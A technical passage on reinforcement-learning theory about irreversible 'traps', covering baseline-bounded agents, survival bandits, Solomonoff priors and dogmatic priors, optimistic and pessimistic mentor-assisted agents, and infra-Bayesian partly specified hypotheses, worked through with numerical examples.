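If the baseline's total risk is 0.1 per cent, as it is over 1,000 steps at a density of one in a million, an agent with k = 20 has a risk of at most 2 per cent. The agent can enforce this limit without knowing the environment. The probability of a history is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the responses. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel when the history's probability under π is divided by its probability under σ, leaving the product of the ratios π(a | h)/σ(a | h) over all the steps.

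But this product grows very fast. If the baseline picks each of two actions with probability 1/2 and the agent deliberately picks one of them, the product doubles. Four such choices bring it to 16 and a fifth to 32, so an agent with k = 20 can make only four of them in its lifetime.

Spreading the allowance over many choices does not help much. Suppose that on each of 100 rounds the baseline earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, averaging 50 in total. A 0.1-quantilizer that selects among complete sequences of actions draws from the best tenth of them, which average about 59. Over 10,000 rounds, the best tenth average about 5,088, so the gain per round falls from 0.09 to 0.009. Over a long enough life, the agent does hardly better per round than the baseline. MIRI likewise reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

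Limiting each step separately leaves the agent much freer, because it can then make a deliberate choice at every step. Suppose that π(a | h) ≤ k·σ(a | h) at every step, and that the baseline's chance of entering a trap is at most ε in every situation the agent can reach. The agent's risk is then at most kε at each step and at most kεT over T steps. With k = 20, ε equal to one in a million and 1,000 steps, the limit on total risk is again 2 per cent.

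The second condition is essential. Suppose a corridor has five doors, the last of which leads to hell. At each door, the baseline goes through with probability 1/20 and otherwise walks back to the entrance. In the long run it enters hell about three times per 10 million steps, which is below one in a million. But an agent with k = 20 is allowed to go through every door with certainty, and it then reaches hell in five steps. At each door, the agent is only 20 times as likely as the baseline to go through, but over five doors these ratios multiply to 3.2 million. The baseline's average risk is low because it almost never reaches the fifth door, where its risk of entering hell is 1 in 20.

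Kosoy worked out an intermediate limit for MDPs, which compares how much time the two policies spend in each state. Write Z_π(s) for the share of discounted time that π spends in state s. The agent maximises

E[R] − η · max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s),

where R is the reward that the agent knows about, averaged over Z_π, and η is the largest loss from unlisted dangers that the baseline is assumed to suffer on average. If η = 0.001, raising the ratio from 20 to 100 costs 0.08 in guaranteed value, so the agent should do it only if the known reward rises by more than that.

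This limit rules out the walk down the corridor, because the agent would spend far more time in hell than the baseline does. But it permits some lasting departures from the baseline. If the baseline alternates at random between two levers, each with its own state, an agent that always pulls the left one has a ratio of 2, however long it continues. The best policy under this limit can also be computed in polynomial time, whereas Bayes-optimal planning with traps is NP-hard. But these results are for an MDP that the agent already knows. Unlike the ratio for whole histories, Z_π(s) depends on where actions lead, which is what the agent would have to learn in an unknown MDP.

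### A fixed density and a growing horizon

All these bounds limit the damage over a finite period. A learning guarantee requires regret to vanish as γ approaches 1, and a fixed positive density does not deliver that. Suppose every trap ends all reward. The baseline is still outside all traps after t steps with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ, so the share of value that it loses is

γε / (1 − γ + γε).

The next table gives this share for a density of one in a million, alongside the highest share that an agent with k = 20 at each step could lose.

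| Discount factor γ | Lost by the baseline | Most the agent can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 1% | 17% |
| 0.999999 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.99999999 | 99% | over 99.9% |

A better learning method would not change this conclusion. In the example of the panel with two buttons and the option of waiting, if the baseline presses each button with probability ε and otherwise waits, both environments, X and Y, have a trap density of ε until the first press. However small ε is, the pair is as unlearnable as it is without a baseline. Kosoy expected a bound for unknown MDPs to contain a term proportional to the baseline's rate of falling into traps, and such a term does not shrink as the agent learns.

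The loss from traps vanishes if their density falls faster than the horizon grows, so that ε/(1 − γ) goes to zero. The environment is the same at every horizon, so only a change in the baseline can lower the density. An agent with a longer horizon can follow a more careful baseline because it has time to learn more slowly. If the density instead falls with time, for example as ε/t² at step t, the total risk stays below 1.65ε. Some loss then remains, but few people would care about a risk of one in a million.

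Alternatively, suppose the world has N separate parts, a fatal mistake destroys only the part where it happens, and news of it reaches the other parts. If there are M kinds of fatal mistake, the agent can make each one once and lose at most a fraction M/N of the total value. With 100 kinds of mistake and a million parts, the loss is at most 0.01 per cent. It goes to zero if the number of parts grows with the horizon, or if new parts replace the destroyed ones. Treating human lives as episodes relies on this mechanism, since people die of their mistakes and others learn from their deaths. The argument works only if no mistake destroys all the parts at once.

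### Bandits that can go bankrupt

Statisticians study a simpler case of permanent loss, in which an agent plays slot machines with a starting budget B. Each play changes the budget by between −1 and 1, and play stops for good if the budget reaches zero. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) is motivated by investing and by clinical trials, where an ethics committee may decide in advance how much harm to patients will end the experiment.

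There is a proof that, for a fixed budget, no policy does well on every set of machines. For any policy, there are machines on which another policy earns more, by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. When ruin is impossible, this shortfall can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Ruin in this setting takes many losses, however, so the agent has some warning and some room to experiment. For machines that pay −1, 0 or 1, Riou and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability of ruin. Divide the budget into shares B₁, …, B_K, one for each machine. For any policy, there are machines on which its probability of ruin is at least

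the product over all machines i of min(1, (ℓᵢ/wᵢ)^Bᵢ),

where ℓᵢ and wᵢ are the probabilities that machine i pays −1 and 1. The bound falls exponentially as the budget grows. A simple rule achieves it, which is to stop playing a machine once it has lost its share of the budget.

Suppose one machine wins 60 per cent of the time and loses 40 per cent, while another loses at least as often as it wins. An agent that splits a budget of 20 evenly between them has a (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7 per cent, chance of ruin. An agent that knew which machine was better could devote the whole budget to it and reduce that chance to 0.03 per cent. With a budget of 2, the probabilities are 67 and 44 per cent, so even perfect knowledge gives little protection to an agent with almost no budget left.

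The simple rule earns too little, because it may abandon a good machine after a run of bad luck. Riou and colleagues therefore add a schedule that resumes exploration whenever the budget has grown enough. They prove that no policy can do better than the resulting one on some machines without doing worse on others. This property, called Pareto optimality, is much weaker than vanishing regret, but it may be the strongest guarantee possible when the budget is fixed.

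Most of the danger in these problems comes at the start. An agent that survives the first √T of T rounds has usually built up a budget of order √T, and its risk of ruin is then almost zero. The trap density therefore falls with time, as in the ε/t² example, but the early risk does not depend on T, so the regret per round does not vanish as T grows. Removing the early risk would require a starting budget that grows with T.

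If one of the K machines never loses and the budget exceeds K − 1, an agent that always plays the machine with the best average so far cannot go bankrupt, even if it does not know at the outset which machine is safe. It can lose at most 1 on each of the other machines before it moves on. Riou and colleagues point out that most of the situations that motivated their work, such as medical trials, offer no such safe option.

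Others have changed the agent's goal. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) has the agent both maximise its reward and avoid ruin, with a parameter λ that sets the weight on the second goal. A high λ makes the agent more cautious with the knowledge it has, but the lower bound on ruin applies to every policy, however cautious.

### Unusual actions and distant goals

If the trap density is at most ε in a given situation, any action that the baseline takes there with a probability above ε cannot be a trap, but rarer actions can be. At a density of one in a million, for example, an action that the baseline would take once in two million tries could lead to certain ruin without violating the assumption. An optimiser that looks for unusually effective plans will find many of its candidates among these rarer actions. With k = 20 at each step, the agent can take such an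 action at most once in 100,000 tries, but this limit also makes it avoid nearly all unusual actions, whether they are harmful or not.

Keeping the agent close to the baseline severely limits its performance if the best policy lies far from the baseline. In the earlier example of a terminal that opens only to a password of 40 binary digits, a baseline that types at random enters the right password in one attempt in 1.1 trillion. Even an agent that has learned the password can raise this only to one in 55 billion if it may make no sequence of 40 keystrokes more than 20 times as likely as the baseline does.

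One can avoid the problem by measuring regret, as Kosoy planned to do, against the best value attainable under the limit instead of V\*. If the density falls fast enough and the rest of the agent's uncertainty is learnable, regret in this sense can go to zero. But this guarantees improvement only within a certain distance of the baseline, so its usefulness depends on how good the baseline already was. For example, an agent restricted to small departures from the behaviour of berry gatherers would not design rockets.

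It is also hard to tell whether the density is low enough. If a baseline has run for n steps without entering a trap, the data rule out densities above about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. To keep kεT below 1 per cent with k = 20, ε must be at most 1/(2,000·T), so the trap-free record must be about 6,000 times as long as the period the agent wants protected. This estimate is too optimistic for traps that kill the observer, because every surviving observer has a trap-free record whatever the density. The case for a low density must therefore rest largely on reasons why damage is difficult to cause or slow to spread.

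*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists three directions for research on traps, none of which starts by assuming how common traps are. The closest one starts from a baseline that the agent knows to be safe, which amounts to assuming a trap density of zero.

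## Giving simpler worlds more weight

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, a rule called Occam's razor. An agent could use the same rule to judge how likely traps are. If simple worlds are more likely than complicated ones, contrived dangers should be unlikely, and the agent would not need a baseline policy to protect it. Testing this idea requires a measure of simplicity.

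### Description length and AIXI

The *description length* K(μ) of an environment μ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The program runs on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can execute any program. The *Solomonoff prior*, named after Ray Solomonoff, gives each environment the weight

w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)).

Each extra bit halves the weight, just as it halves the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. AIXI is the agent that follows the Bayes-optimal policy for this prior over all computable environments. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts from AIXI because AIXI combines learning from evidence, Occam's razor and planning towards a goal. No computer could run AIXI, so it serves as an ideal.

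For pure prediction, the prior works very well. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, cite a theorem that the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence of zeros and ones is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's description length. The choice of machine hardly matters, because a program for one machine runs on another with the addition of a fixed-length translator. Switching machines therefore changes description lengths, and the bound on errors, by at most a constant.

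A predictor can tolerate a constant number of errors because each one reveals the correct digit and does no further harm, but a single error is catastrophic for an agent in front of the two-button panel.

### The mirror world

Adding an instruction that swaps the two buttons turns any program for environment X, in which button A leads to heaven, into a program for its mirror world Y. If the instruction takes c bits, then K(Y) ≤ K(X) + c, and the same argument in reverse gives K(X) ≤ K(Y) + c. The two weights therefore differ by a factor of at most 2ᶜ. The instruction's length doesn't depend on how complicated the world is, so even a world that takes a million bits to describe has a mirror world whose description is at most c bits longer.

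Suppose the shortest descriptions of X and Y take 10 and 12 bits. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096. If the agent considers only these two environments, rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 gives 0.8 and 0.2. The Bayes-optimal policy presses A, which has a regret of 0 in X and 1 in Y, so its average regret is

0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.2.

The discount factor γ does not appear in this sum, so the average regret is 0.2 at every horizon. A gap of 10 bits between the two descriptions would lower it to about 0.001, and a gap of 20 bits to about one in a million, but no finite gap would reduce it to zero.

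An agent whose prior follows Occam's razor therefore loses only 0.2 on average, even though no method can keep its regret below 1/2 in both environments. It still loses everything if Y is real. A large gap between the two worlds' weights would also be hard to justify, because exchanging two buttons is about as simple as a change to a world can be. Which world counts as simpler may even depend on the machine used to measure simplicity.

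Late traps have a similar effect. A world could match the true one except that some ordinary action becomes fatal at a particular step around the millionth. Specifying the step takes roughly 20 to 30 bits, so this world starts with between a millionth and a billionth of the true world's weight. Until that step, the two worlds predict the same observations, so safe experience doesn't change the ratio of their weights.

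Leike and Hutter took the exchange of actions to its limit with the *indifference prior*, for an agent that has two actions and cares only about its first m steps. The first m bits of every program on their modified machine determine, for each step, whether the machine exchanges the two actions. All 2ᵐ patterns are equally likely, so whatever the agent does has the same average result, and every policy is Bayes-optimal. They consider this machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits, but it is still universal, and its prior still favours short programs.

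### Bayesian paranoia

A prior that favours simplicity can also make an agent too cautious. The hypothesis that some harmless act leads to ruin may be very simple, and an agent that takes it seriously will never test it. In Kosoy's example, an agent finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, so it never lifts the arm and never learns otherwise. She calls this *Bayesian paranoia*.

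Suppose the agent earns a reward of s per step with its arm down. With probability p, lifting the arm leads to hell. Otherwise, lifting it raises the reward to s + g forever. Lifting is then worth (1 − p)(s + g), so the agent does it only if

p < g/(s + g).

With s = 0.9 and g = 0.1, the agent keeps its arm down whenever p is above 0.1. If raising the arm is harmless, the agent loses 0.1 per step forever. A longer horizon does not help, because γ does not appear in the condition. An agent that is already doing well is the easiest to deter, because it has little reward left to gain and far more to lose.

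Leike and Hutter proved that the Solomonoff approach allows this failure in an extreme form. They start with any computable policy π, any small number ε and an ordinary Solomonoff mixture ξ, the weighted average of all computable environments. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure. The new prior mixes the two with weights in the ratio 1 to ε. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so this ratio never changes. Departing from π is worth at most

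ε/(1 + ε),

because the agent gets nothing if ν is real. Following π is worth as much as it was under ξ. So as long as that value stays above ε, the agent never departs. With ε = 0.01, an agent that expects only 0.02 from π will stick to it, even if another action would in fact earn 1 at every step.

This is called a *dogmatic prior* because fear of hell makes the agent follow an arbitrary policy π. It can keep an agent at any slot machine that pays something on average. It can also make AIXI predict only every third digit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that looks only one step ahead is immune in the prediction task, because a later hell does not affect its choices. Another exception is a class of MDPs in which the agent can always recover, since these contain no hell, provided that the agent's horizon keeps growing.

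Dogmatic priors are possible even on machines that pass a standard proposed test of naturalness, which requires short translators between the chosen machine and some reference machine. Programs for the reference machine need only log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, to run on the dogmatic machine, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The translator in the other direction has to describe π, but this takes few bits if π is a simple rule such as "do nothing". The test also leaves open which reference machine to use. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist.

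A difference of a constant number of bits can therefore determine every action an agent takes, even though it is harmless in prediction. With a suitably chosen machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum on the Legg–Hutter measure, which equates intelligence with average reward under such a prior. Leike describes another bad prior, the Gödel prior, which prevents a version of AIXI with limited computing resources from acting at all.

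*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a bad universal prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally, and suggests adding exploration, for example through Thompson sampling. Exploration stops the agent from permanently avoiding a harmless action that its prior wrongly predicts will be catastrophic, but it also means the agent will eventually try such an action when the prediction is correct.

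### Simple worlds that are slow to learn

Even without traps, simplicity would not be enough for fast learning. One might expect an agent to learn a simple world quickly because there is less to learn. Russo and Van Roy proved a result of this kind for slot-machine problems, where regret grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, a measure of how much the agent has yet to learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers whether a similar result could hold for environments without traps, with a regret bound that grows moderately with the description length and the diameter.

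Kosoy's password-guessing game, the terminal described earlier, rules this out. With a 40-digit password, the terminal takes about 40 bits plus a constant to describe, and an agent that knows the password can reach any state in about 40 steps. Both numbers are small, but the time needed to guess the password grows exponentially with its length.

Occam's razor helps only if the password is simple. An agent that tries passwords in order of description length finds one with a k-bit description within 2^(k+1) attempts, because fewer than 2^(k+1) programs have at most k bits. It would soon try a string of 40 zeros, for example, which has a short description. But fewer than one in 1,000 passwords have a description more than 10 bits shorter than the password itself, so for nearly all passwords the search is still very long.

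The search time thus grows exponentially with description length, whereas the number of prediction errors grows only in proportion to it. This is because a predictor sees the right digit after getting one wrong, while an agent that types a wrong password learns only that this password is wrong.

### Expecting the best

Paranoia comes from giving too much weight to bad possibilities, so one remedy is to ignore them until they come true. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that starts with a finite list of deterministic environments. It picks the environment in which it could get the most reward and follows the best policy for it. If an observation contradicts that environment, the agent deletes every environment the observation rules out and picks again.

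The method works because a mistaken hypothesis either fails visibly or does no harm. If the agent expects to earn 1 per step and keeps earning 1, it does not matter that its picture of the world is wrong. If it earns less, it has learned something. Since the list is finite, the agent runs out of mistakes, and from some step onwards it earns the most that is still possible. The number of steps on which it falls short of the best available value by more than δ is at most

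N · ln(1/δ)/(1 − γ),

where N is the number of environments and values lie between 0 and 1. With 10 environments, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is about 4,600 steps.

This agent lifts its arm at once, because one of its hypotheses predicts a reward of 1 instead of 0.9 for doing so. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to Bayesian agents. They show that AIXI does become asymptotically optimal if its prior gives the true environment some fixed share of the weight and its estimate of the best attainable value never stays below the true value. The paranoid agent fails the second condition, because it believes 0.9 is the best it can do when it could get 1.

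Optimism conflicts with the usual rules of rational choice. Suppose one option has a return between 0.7 and 0.8, and another between 0.2 and 0.85, with all values in each range equally likely. The second has a lower average (0.525 against 0.75), but an optimist chooses it because its best case is better. Sunehag and Hutter defend this by weakening the axioms of rational choice so that an agent may accept either side of the same bet. They argue that an agent facing a long series of choices sometimes has to accept a bet to find out how it turns out.

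That reason fails when a single bet can end the series. At the two-button panel, the highest achievable value is 1 in both environments, so the optimist chooses whichever environment comes first on its list. If it lands in hell, it still counts as asymptotically optimal, just as Thompson sampling does. The 2015 paper acknowledges that an agent could satisfy such a guarantee by destroying itself. It suggests that the agent first rule out every action that is disastrous in some environment on its list, then choose optimistically among the rest. At the panel this rules out both buttons, so the agent still has no way to choose between them.

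### A prior that expects low regret

Kosoy also thinks that some optimism belongs to rationality, and points out that early experimenters with electricity and magnetism did not know enough physics to rule out disaster. But she was not convinced by Sunehag and Hutter's version, and sketched one that changes the prior instead of the decision rule. It gives less weight to worlds in which the agent would suffer large regret:

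w(μ) = (1/Z) · w₀(μ) · exp(−β · Reg(π, μ)).

Here w₀ is an ordinary universal prior, such as Solomonoff's, and w is the optimistic prior that replaces it. The policy π is Bayes-optimal for w, apart from random errors whose size depends on the parameter θ. Reg(π, μ) is the regret of π in the environment μ. β controls how strongly regret counts against a world, and Z makes the new weights add up to 1. If β = 0, w is the same as w₀. A larger θ favours worlds that leave the agent room for error.

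The equation is circular, because w and π depend on each other. A solution is a *fixed point*, a prior that the formula maps to itself. Kosoy compares this to a cooperative game in which one player picks the world, the other picks the policy, and both want low regret.

An exchange between Kosoy and a critic illustrates the formula's purpose. Suppose an agent gives 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would do good, perhaps by eliminating other destructive technologies for a long time. The critic objected that an agent using Thompson sampling would have a 5 per cent chance of starting a war each time it drew a hypothesis. If its beliefs did not change, war would be more likely than not after 14 draws. Kosoy replied that the agent's initial policy, which favours peace, has high regret if war is good. An agent that penalises regret would therefore discard the pro-war hypothesis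 before acting on it.

With β = 5 and no random errors, the two-button example starts with weights of 0.8 for X and 0.2 for Y. If the agent presses A, its regret is 0 in X and 1 in Y, so the formula multiplies Y's weight by e⁻⁵, or 0.0067. After rescaling, Y has a weight of 0.0017, so the agent does press A. Pressing B is also a solution, because the penalty then falls on X, whose weight drops to 0.026, and B becomes the best choice.

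| Solution | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Average regret under the new prior | Average regret under the original prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Press B | 0.026 | 0.974 | 0.026 | 0.8 |

Kosoy mentions that one could keep only the solutions that the players cannot jointly improve on, which would select the first row. But if the two descriptions were equally long, nothing would favour either solution, and the formula would arbitrarily exclude one of two mirror worlds.

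The critic called the proposal a hack because it assumes that the world is kind in some general, unexplained way, when an agent should expect kindness only in the specific ways that its knowledge of the world supports. The critic compared this to assuming that things somehow end up lower than expected, without having a theory of gravity. The last column of the table supports the objection. The new prior makes the agent more confident that it will do well, but the agent still presses A and still ends up in hell if Y is real. Only an independent reason to think that worlds with high regret are rare could justify the formula.

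### Using paranoia deliberately

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes use of the fear of hell instead of suppressing it. At each step, the agent ranks environments by their current probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches α, for example 95 per cent. It then prefers the policy whose worst value among these environments is highest. Because α is below 1, the agent can ignore very improbable dangers. The paper cites experiments by Gaskett (2003), which found that always planning for the worst does more harm than good.

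Such an agent would explore very little by itself, so it can ask a mentor to choose an action. To decide when to ask, it draws an environment and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It asks if the mentor's value in that environment would exceed the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is zero. If the two environments at the panel have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, an agent with α = 0.95 considers both. Each button then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent asks the mentor to choose.

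Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking goes to zero. They also prove a safety result about any event E that has not yet happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − α)/(c · w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. The number c compares it with a second environment, which is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. If specifying E takes 10 extra bits, c is about 1/1,000. As in the dogmatic prior, the two environments agree on everything the agent has seen, so their relative weights never change. If α is high enough, the second environment always stays in view, and causing E always has a worst-case value of zero.

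The result's main attraction is that the designers do not need to know what E is. But α may have to be extremely high. If w(μ) is 1/2 and E takes 10 extra bits, keeping the risk near 1 per cent requires α = 0.999995. If the true environment starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, α must be even closer to 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first so that the true environment can gain weight.

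The proofs also assume that the class of environments includes the true one and, for every event the agent should avoid, a version of each environment in which that event leads to zero reward. The agent's hypotheses must include the mentor's actual policy, and real rewards must stay above some positive minimum. The general agent is computationally intractable. The protection against an event ends once that event has happened, so if the mentor causes a disaster, the guarantee no longer covers the agent causing it again.

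The agent's guarantee is relative to the mentor, and it includes no convergence rate and no bound on regret against the best policy. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent can surpass a mentor in a toy case where the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 1/2. The agent chooses the better action more than half the time. For complex environments, they offer only informal arguments that the agent would outperform a human.

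Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain similar caution from an agent that maximises ordinary expected value. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, trying something new can gain it little but could lose it a lot. In the example with the arm, the agent earns 0.9 and could earn 1. With L = 1,000, it lifts the arm only if the probability of permanent hell is below about 1 in 10,000, whereas with L = 0 the threshold would be 1 in 10.

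The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it expects falls to −1 or lower. It also occasionally follows a randomly chosen mentor, which lets it discover good strategies that its own caution would rule out. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it matches or beats its best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, a rate that the 2020 agent lacked. Their bound depends only on the logarithm of the true environment's prior weight, so it grows in proportion to description length, not exponentially. A mentor who knows the password can type it. They also prove that an event with a sufficiently short description never happens for the first time through the agent's own optimising, though it may through a mentor's action.

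The rate holds for a fixed discount factor, and parts of the bound grow with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), so the result does not carry over directly to the long-horizon limit. The agent also becomes independent of its mentors slowly. With γ = 0.99, under the theorem's schedule, it follows them about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps and about 4 per cent after a trillion.

Like the 2020 agent, this one must give the true environment positive weight from the start. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that this assumption is questionable even for AIXI, whose hypotheses include every computable world. AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses exclude any world that contains another AIXI. An agent with realistic computing power can consider far fewer worlds, and the real one is probably too complicated to be among them.

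## Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

The real world is too complicated for a practical agent's hypotheses, partly because it contains the agent itself, along with people and machines that may be at least as complicated. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that any exact description of the physical world as an MDP would need an astronomical number of states. The true environment is therefore almost certainly missing from the hypothesis class, so a guarantee that holds for every hypothesis in the class does not cover it. Learning theorists call this situation *nonrealizable*.

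Other agents make the problem worse. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of their game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. If Bob learns to do well against everything in H, his strategy may fall outside H, and Alice then faces an opponent that none of her hypotheses describe. One proposed solution lets the players consult a special oracle. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that they must all use the same oracle, as if someone had coordinated their designs.

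Low regret on every hypothesis in a class does not ensure sensible behaviour even in a simple world just outside the class. Suppose an agent sees a 0 or a 1 at each step and assumes that the digits are independent, like tosses of a possibly biased coin. Action X does not change the reward, and action Y reduces it by one unit. One policy plays Y as long as the digits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches to X for good once the pattern breaks. Whatever the coin's bias, the policy plays Y fewer than 2.2 times on average, so its regret vanishes. But if a clock produces the digits, they may alternate forever, and the agent then plays Y forever. The policy is contrived, but the low-regret guarantee does not rule it out.

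The usual remedy is *agnostic* learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy in some fixed collection. According to Kosoy and Pathak, agnostic reinforcement learning usually takes an infeasible amount of experience. Kosoy's alternative still assumes that the hypothesis class contains a true hypothesis, but each hypothesis can describe only part of the world.

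### Sets of environments

A *partly specified hypothesis* Φ is a non-empty convex set of environments. It fixes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. "Convex" means that if the set contains μ and ν, it also contains every environment that chooses between them at the start by tossing a coin, fair or biased. The value of a policy under Φ is its value in the worst member:

V(π, Φ) = min over μ in Φ of V(π, μ).

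A mixture of two environments is never worse for a policy than the worse of the two, so making the set convex does not change this minimum. The best value that an agent can guarantee itself if it knows Φ and nothing else is

V\*(Φ) = max over π of min over μ in Φ of V(π, μ).

In 2018 Kosoy proposed calling a class H of such hypotheses learnable if there is one learning method for which

V\*(Φ) − V(π_γ, Φ) → 0 as γ → 1, for every Φ in H.

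If every Φ has only one member, this is the ordinary definition of a learnable class. The result about Bayes-optimal behaviour also holds here. If any method learns a countable class, so does the policy that maximises Σ w(Φ) · V(π, Φ), where V takes the worst case within each hypothesis and the weighted sum averages across hypotheses.

A hypothesis is true if the real environment belongs to the set of environments it describes, so several hypotheses can be true at once, such as "the stove is hot" and "the shop opens at nine". An agent with low regret under all of them earns, in the long run, at least roughly what the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. A finite model can also be true of an infinite world. For example, it can divide the world's states into finitely many cells and let an adversary pick the exact state within the cell after each transition.

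The decision rule comes from economics, where it explains why people tend to prefer bets with known odds. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3. A bet on black wins with a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so its worst case is 0 and the rule favours betting on red. Kosoy (2024) notes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that people typically value a bet with unknown odds below one with known even odds, and that no single prior can explain this if they also treat the colours symmetrically. Economists call uncertainty that can't be quantified *Knightian uncertainty*.

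From 2020 onwards, Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed the idea into a theory called *infra-Bayesianism*. One of its main additions is a rule for learning from evidence, which is harder than it looks, as the urn example shows. Suppose the agent wins a prize if the ball is yellow, and otherwise wins the same prize if it has bet correctly on red or black. Planning to bet on black wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportions, while planning to bet on red could win with a probability as low as 1/3. The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it applies Bayes's rule to each possible urn and judges each bet by its worst case, black's probability of winning is 0 and red's is 1/3, so the agent abandons its plan and switches to red.

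The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by adding an offset to each possible urn, which records what the agent would have won in the cases that the evidence has ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a plain account of the method. With b black balls, betting on black is worth

b/90 + (60 − b)/90 = 2/3,

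where (60 − b)/90 is the offset for the yellow balls. Betting on red is worth 30/90 + (60 − b)/90, which can be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore sticks to black. When each hypothesis is a single environment, the rule gives the same choices as Bayes's rule.

### Fuzzy hypotheses

Kosoy's 2018 proposal also allows environments to belong to a hypothesis to a degree. A *fuzzy hypothesis* φ gives each environment a degree of membership φ(μ) between 0 and 1, with at least one environment at 1. The value of a policy is then

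V(π, φ) = min over μ of [V(π, μ) + 1 − φ(μ)].

An environment with membership 1 receives no bonus, so it counts in full. One with membership 0.7 receives a bonus of 0.3, so it determines the minimum only if the policy does especially badly there. One with membership 0 has no effect, because its bonus of 1 is at least as large as any possible value.

These degrees can express promises that have little to do with describing the world. Take any policy σ that achieves a value of 1 in at least one environment, and set φ(μ) = V(σ, μ). Following σ then gives V(σ, μ) + 1 − V(σ, μ) = 1 in every environment, which is the highest value possible. The regret of another policy π is therefore

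1 − V(π, φ) = max over μ of [V(σ, μ) − V(π, μ)].

This regret vanishes exactly when π does at least as well as σ in every environment, up to a shrinking error, so learning φ means learning to match σ in all of them.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses the same device to express agnostic learning. An environment's degree of membership falls as its distance from some simple model grows. Low regret then means that the agent's extra loss is at most proportional to the distance between the model and the true environment.

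But fuzzy hypotheses do not let an agent meet incompatible guarantees. To match both "always press A" and "always press B" at the two-button panel, the agent would need a value of 1 in environment X for the first and 1 in environment Y for the second, which is impossible for the same reason as before.

### The two buttons again

If {X} and {Y} are separate hypotheses, each with one member, the panel problem is unchanged. Both hypotheses have a best value of 1, and every method has a regret of at least 1/2 under one of them.

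Now suppose a single hypothesis Φ leaves open which button is good, so it contains X, Y and all their mixtures. An agent that presses A with probability p has a value of p in X and 1 − p in Y. Its worst case is the smaller of the two, which is highest at p = 1/2. So V\*(Φ) = 1/2, and an agent achieves this by tossing a fair coin. Its regret is then zero at every discount factor, so the class containing only Φ is learnable.

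This resembles the earlier example in which a fair coin inside the environment decides which button is good, but Φ is weaker. With the coin in the environment, it did not matter which button the agent pressed. Φ doesn't specify the probability that either button is good, so an agent that always presses A is guaranteed nothing. The agent can guarantee 1/2 only by tossing its own fair coin to choose a button.

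The guarantee holds again because the benchmark has fallen from 1 to 1/2. The agent still goes to hell as often as it did when it tossed a coin between two separate hypotheses. Adding the sharper hypothesis {X}, according to which A is good, to a class that contains Φ also breaks the guarantee. Low regret under {X} requires p to be close to 1, while low regret under Φ requires it to be close to 1/2. For p between 1/2 and 1, the regrets are 1 − p and p − 1/2, which add up to 1/2, so the larger is at least 1/4.

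| Hypotheses in the class | Best guaranteed values | Lowest achievable maximum regret | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {X}, {Y} | 1, 1 | 1/2 | No |
| Φ | 1/2 | 0 | Yes |
| Φ, {X} | 1/2, 1 | 1/4 | No |
| Φ, {X}, {Y} | 1/2, 1, 1 | 1/2 | No |

To make the panel learnable, it is therefore not enough to add a vague hypothesis. The designer must also remove the sharp ones.

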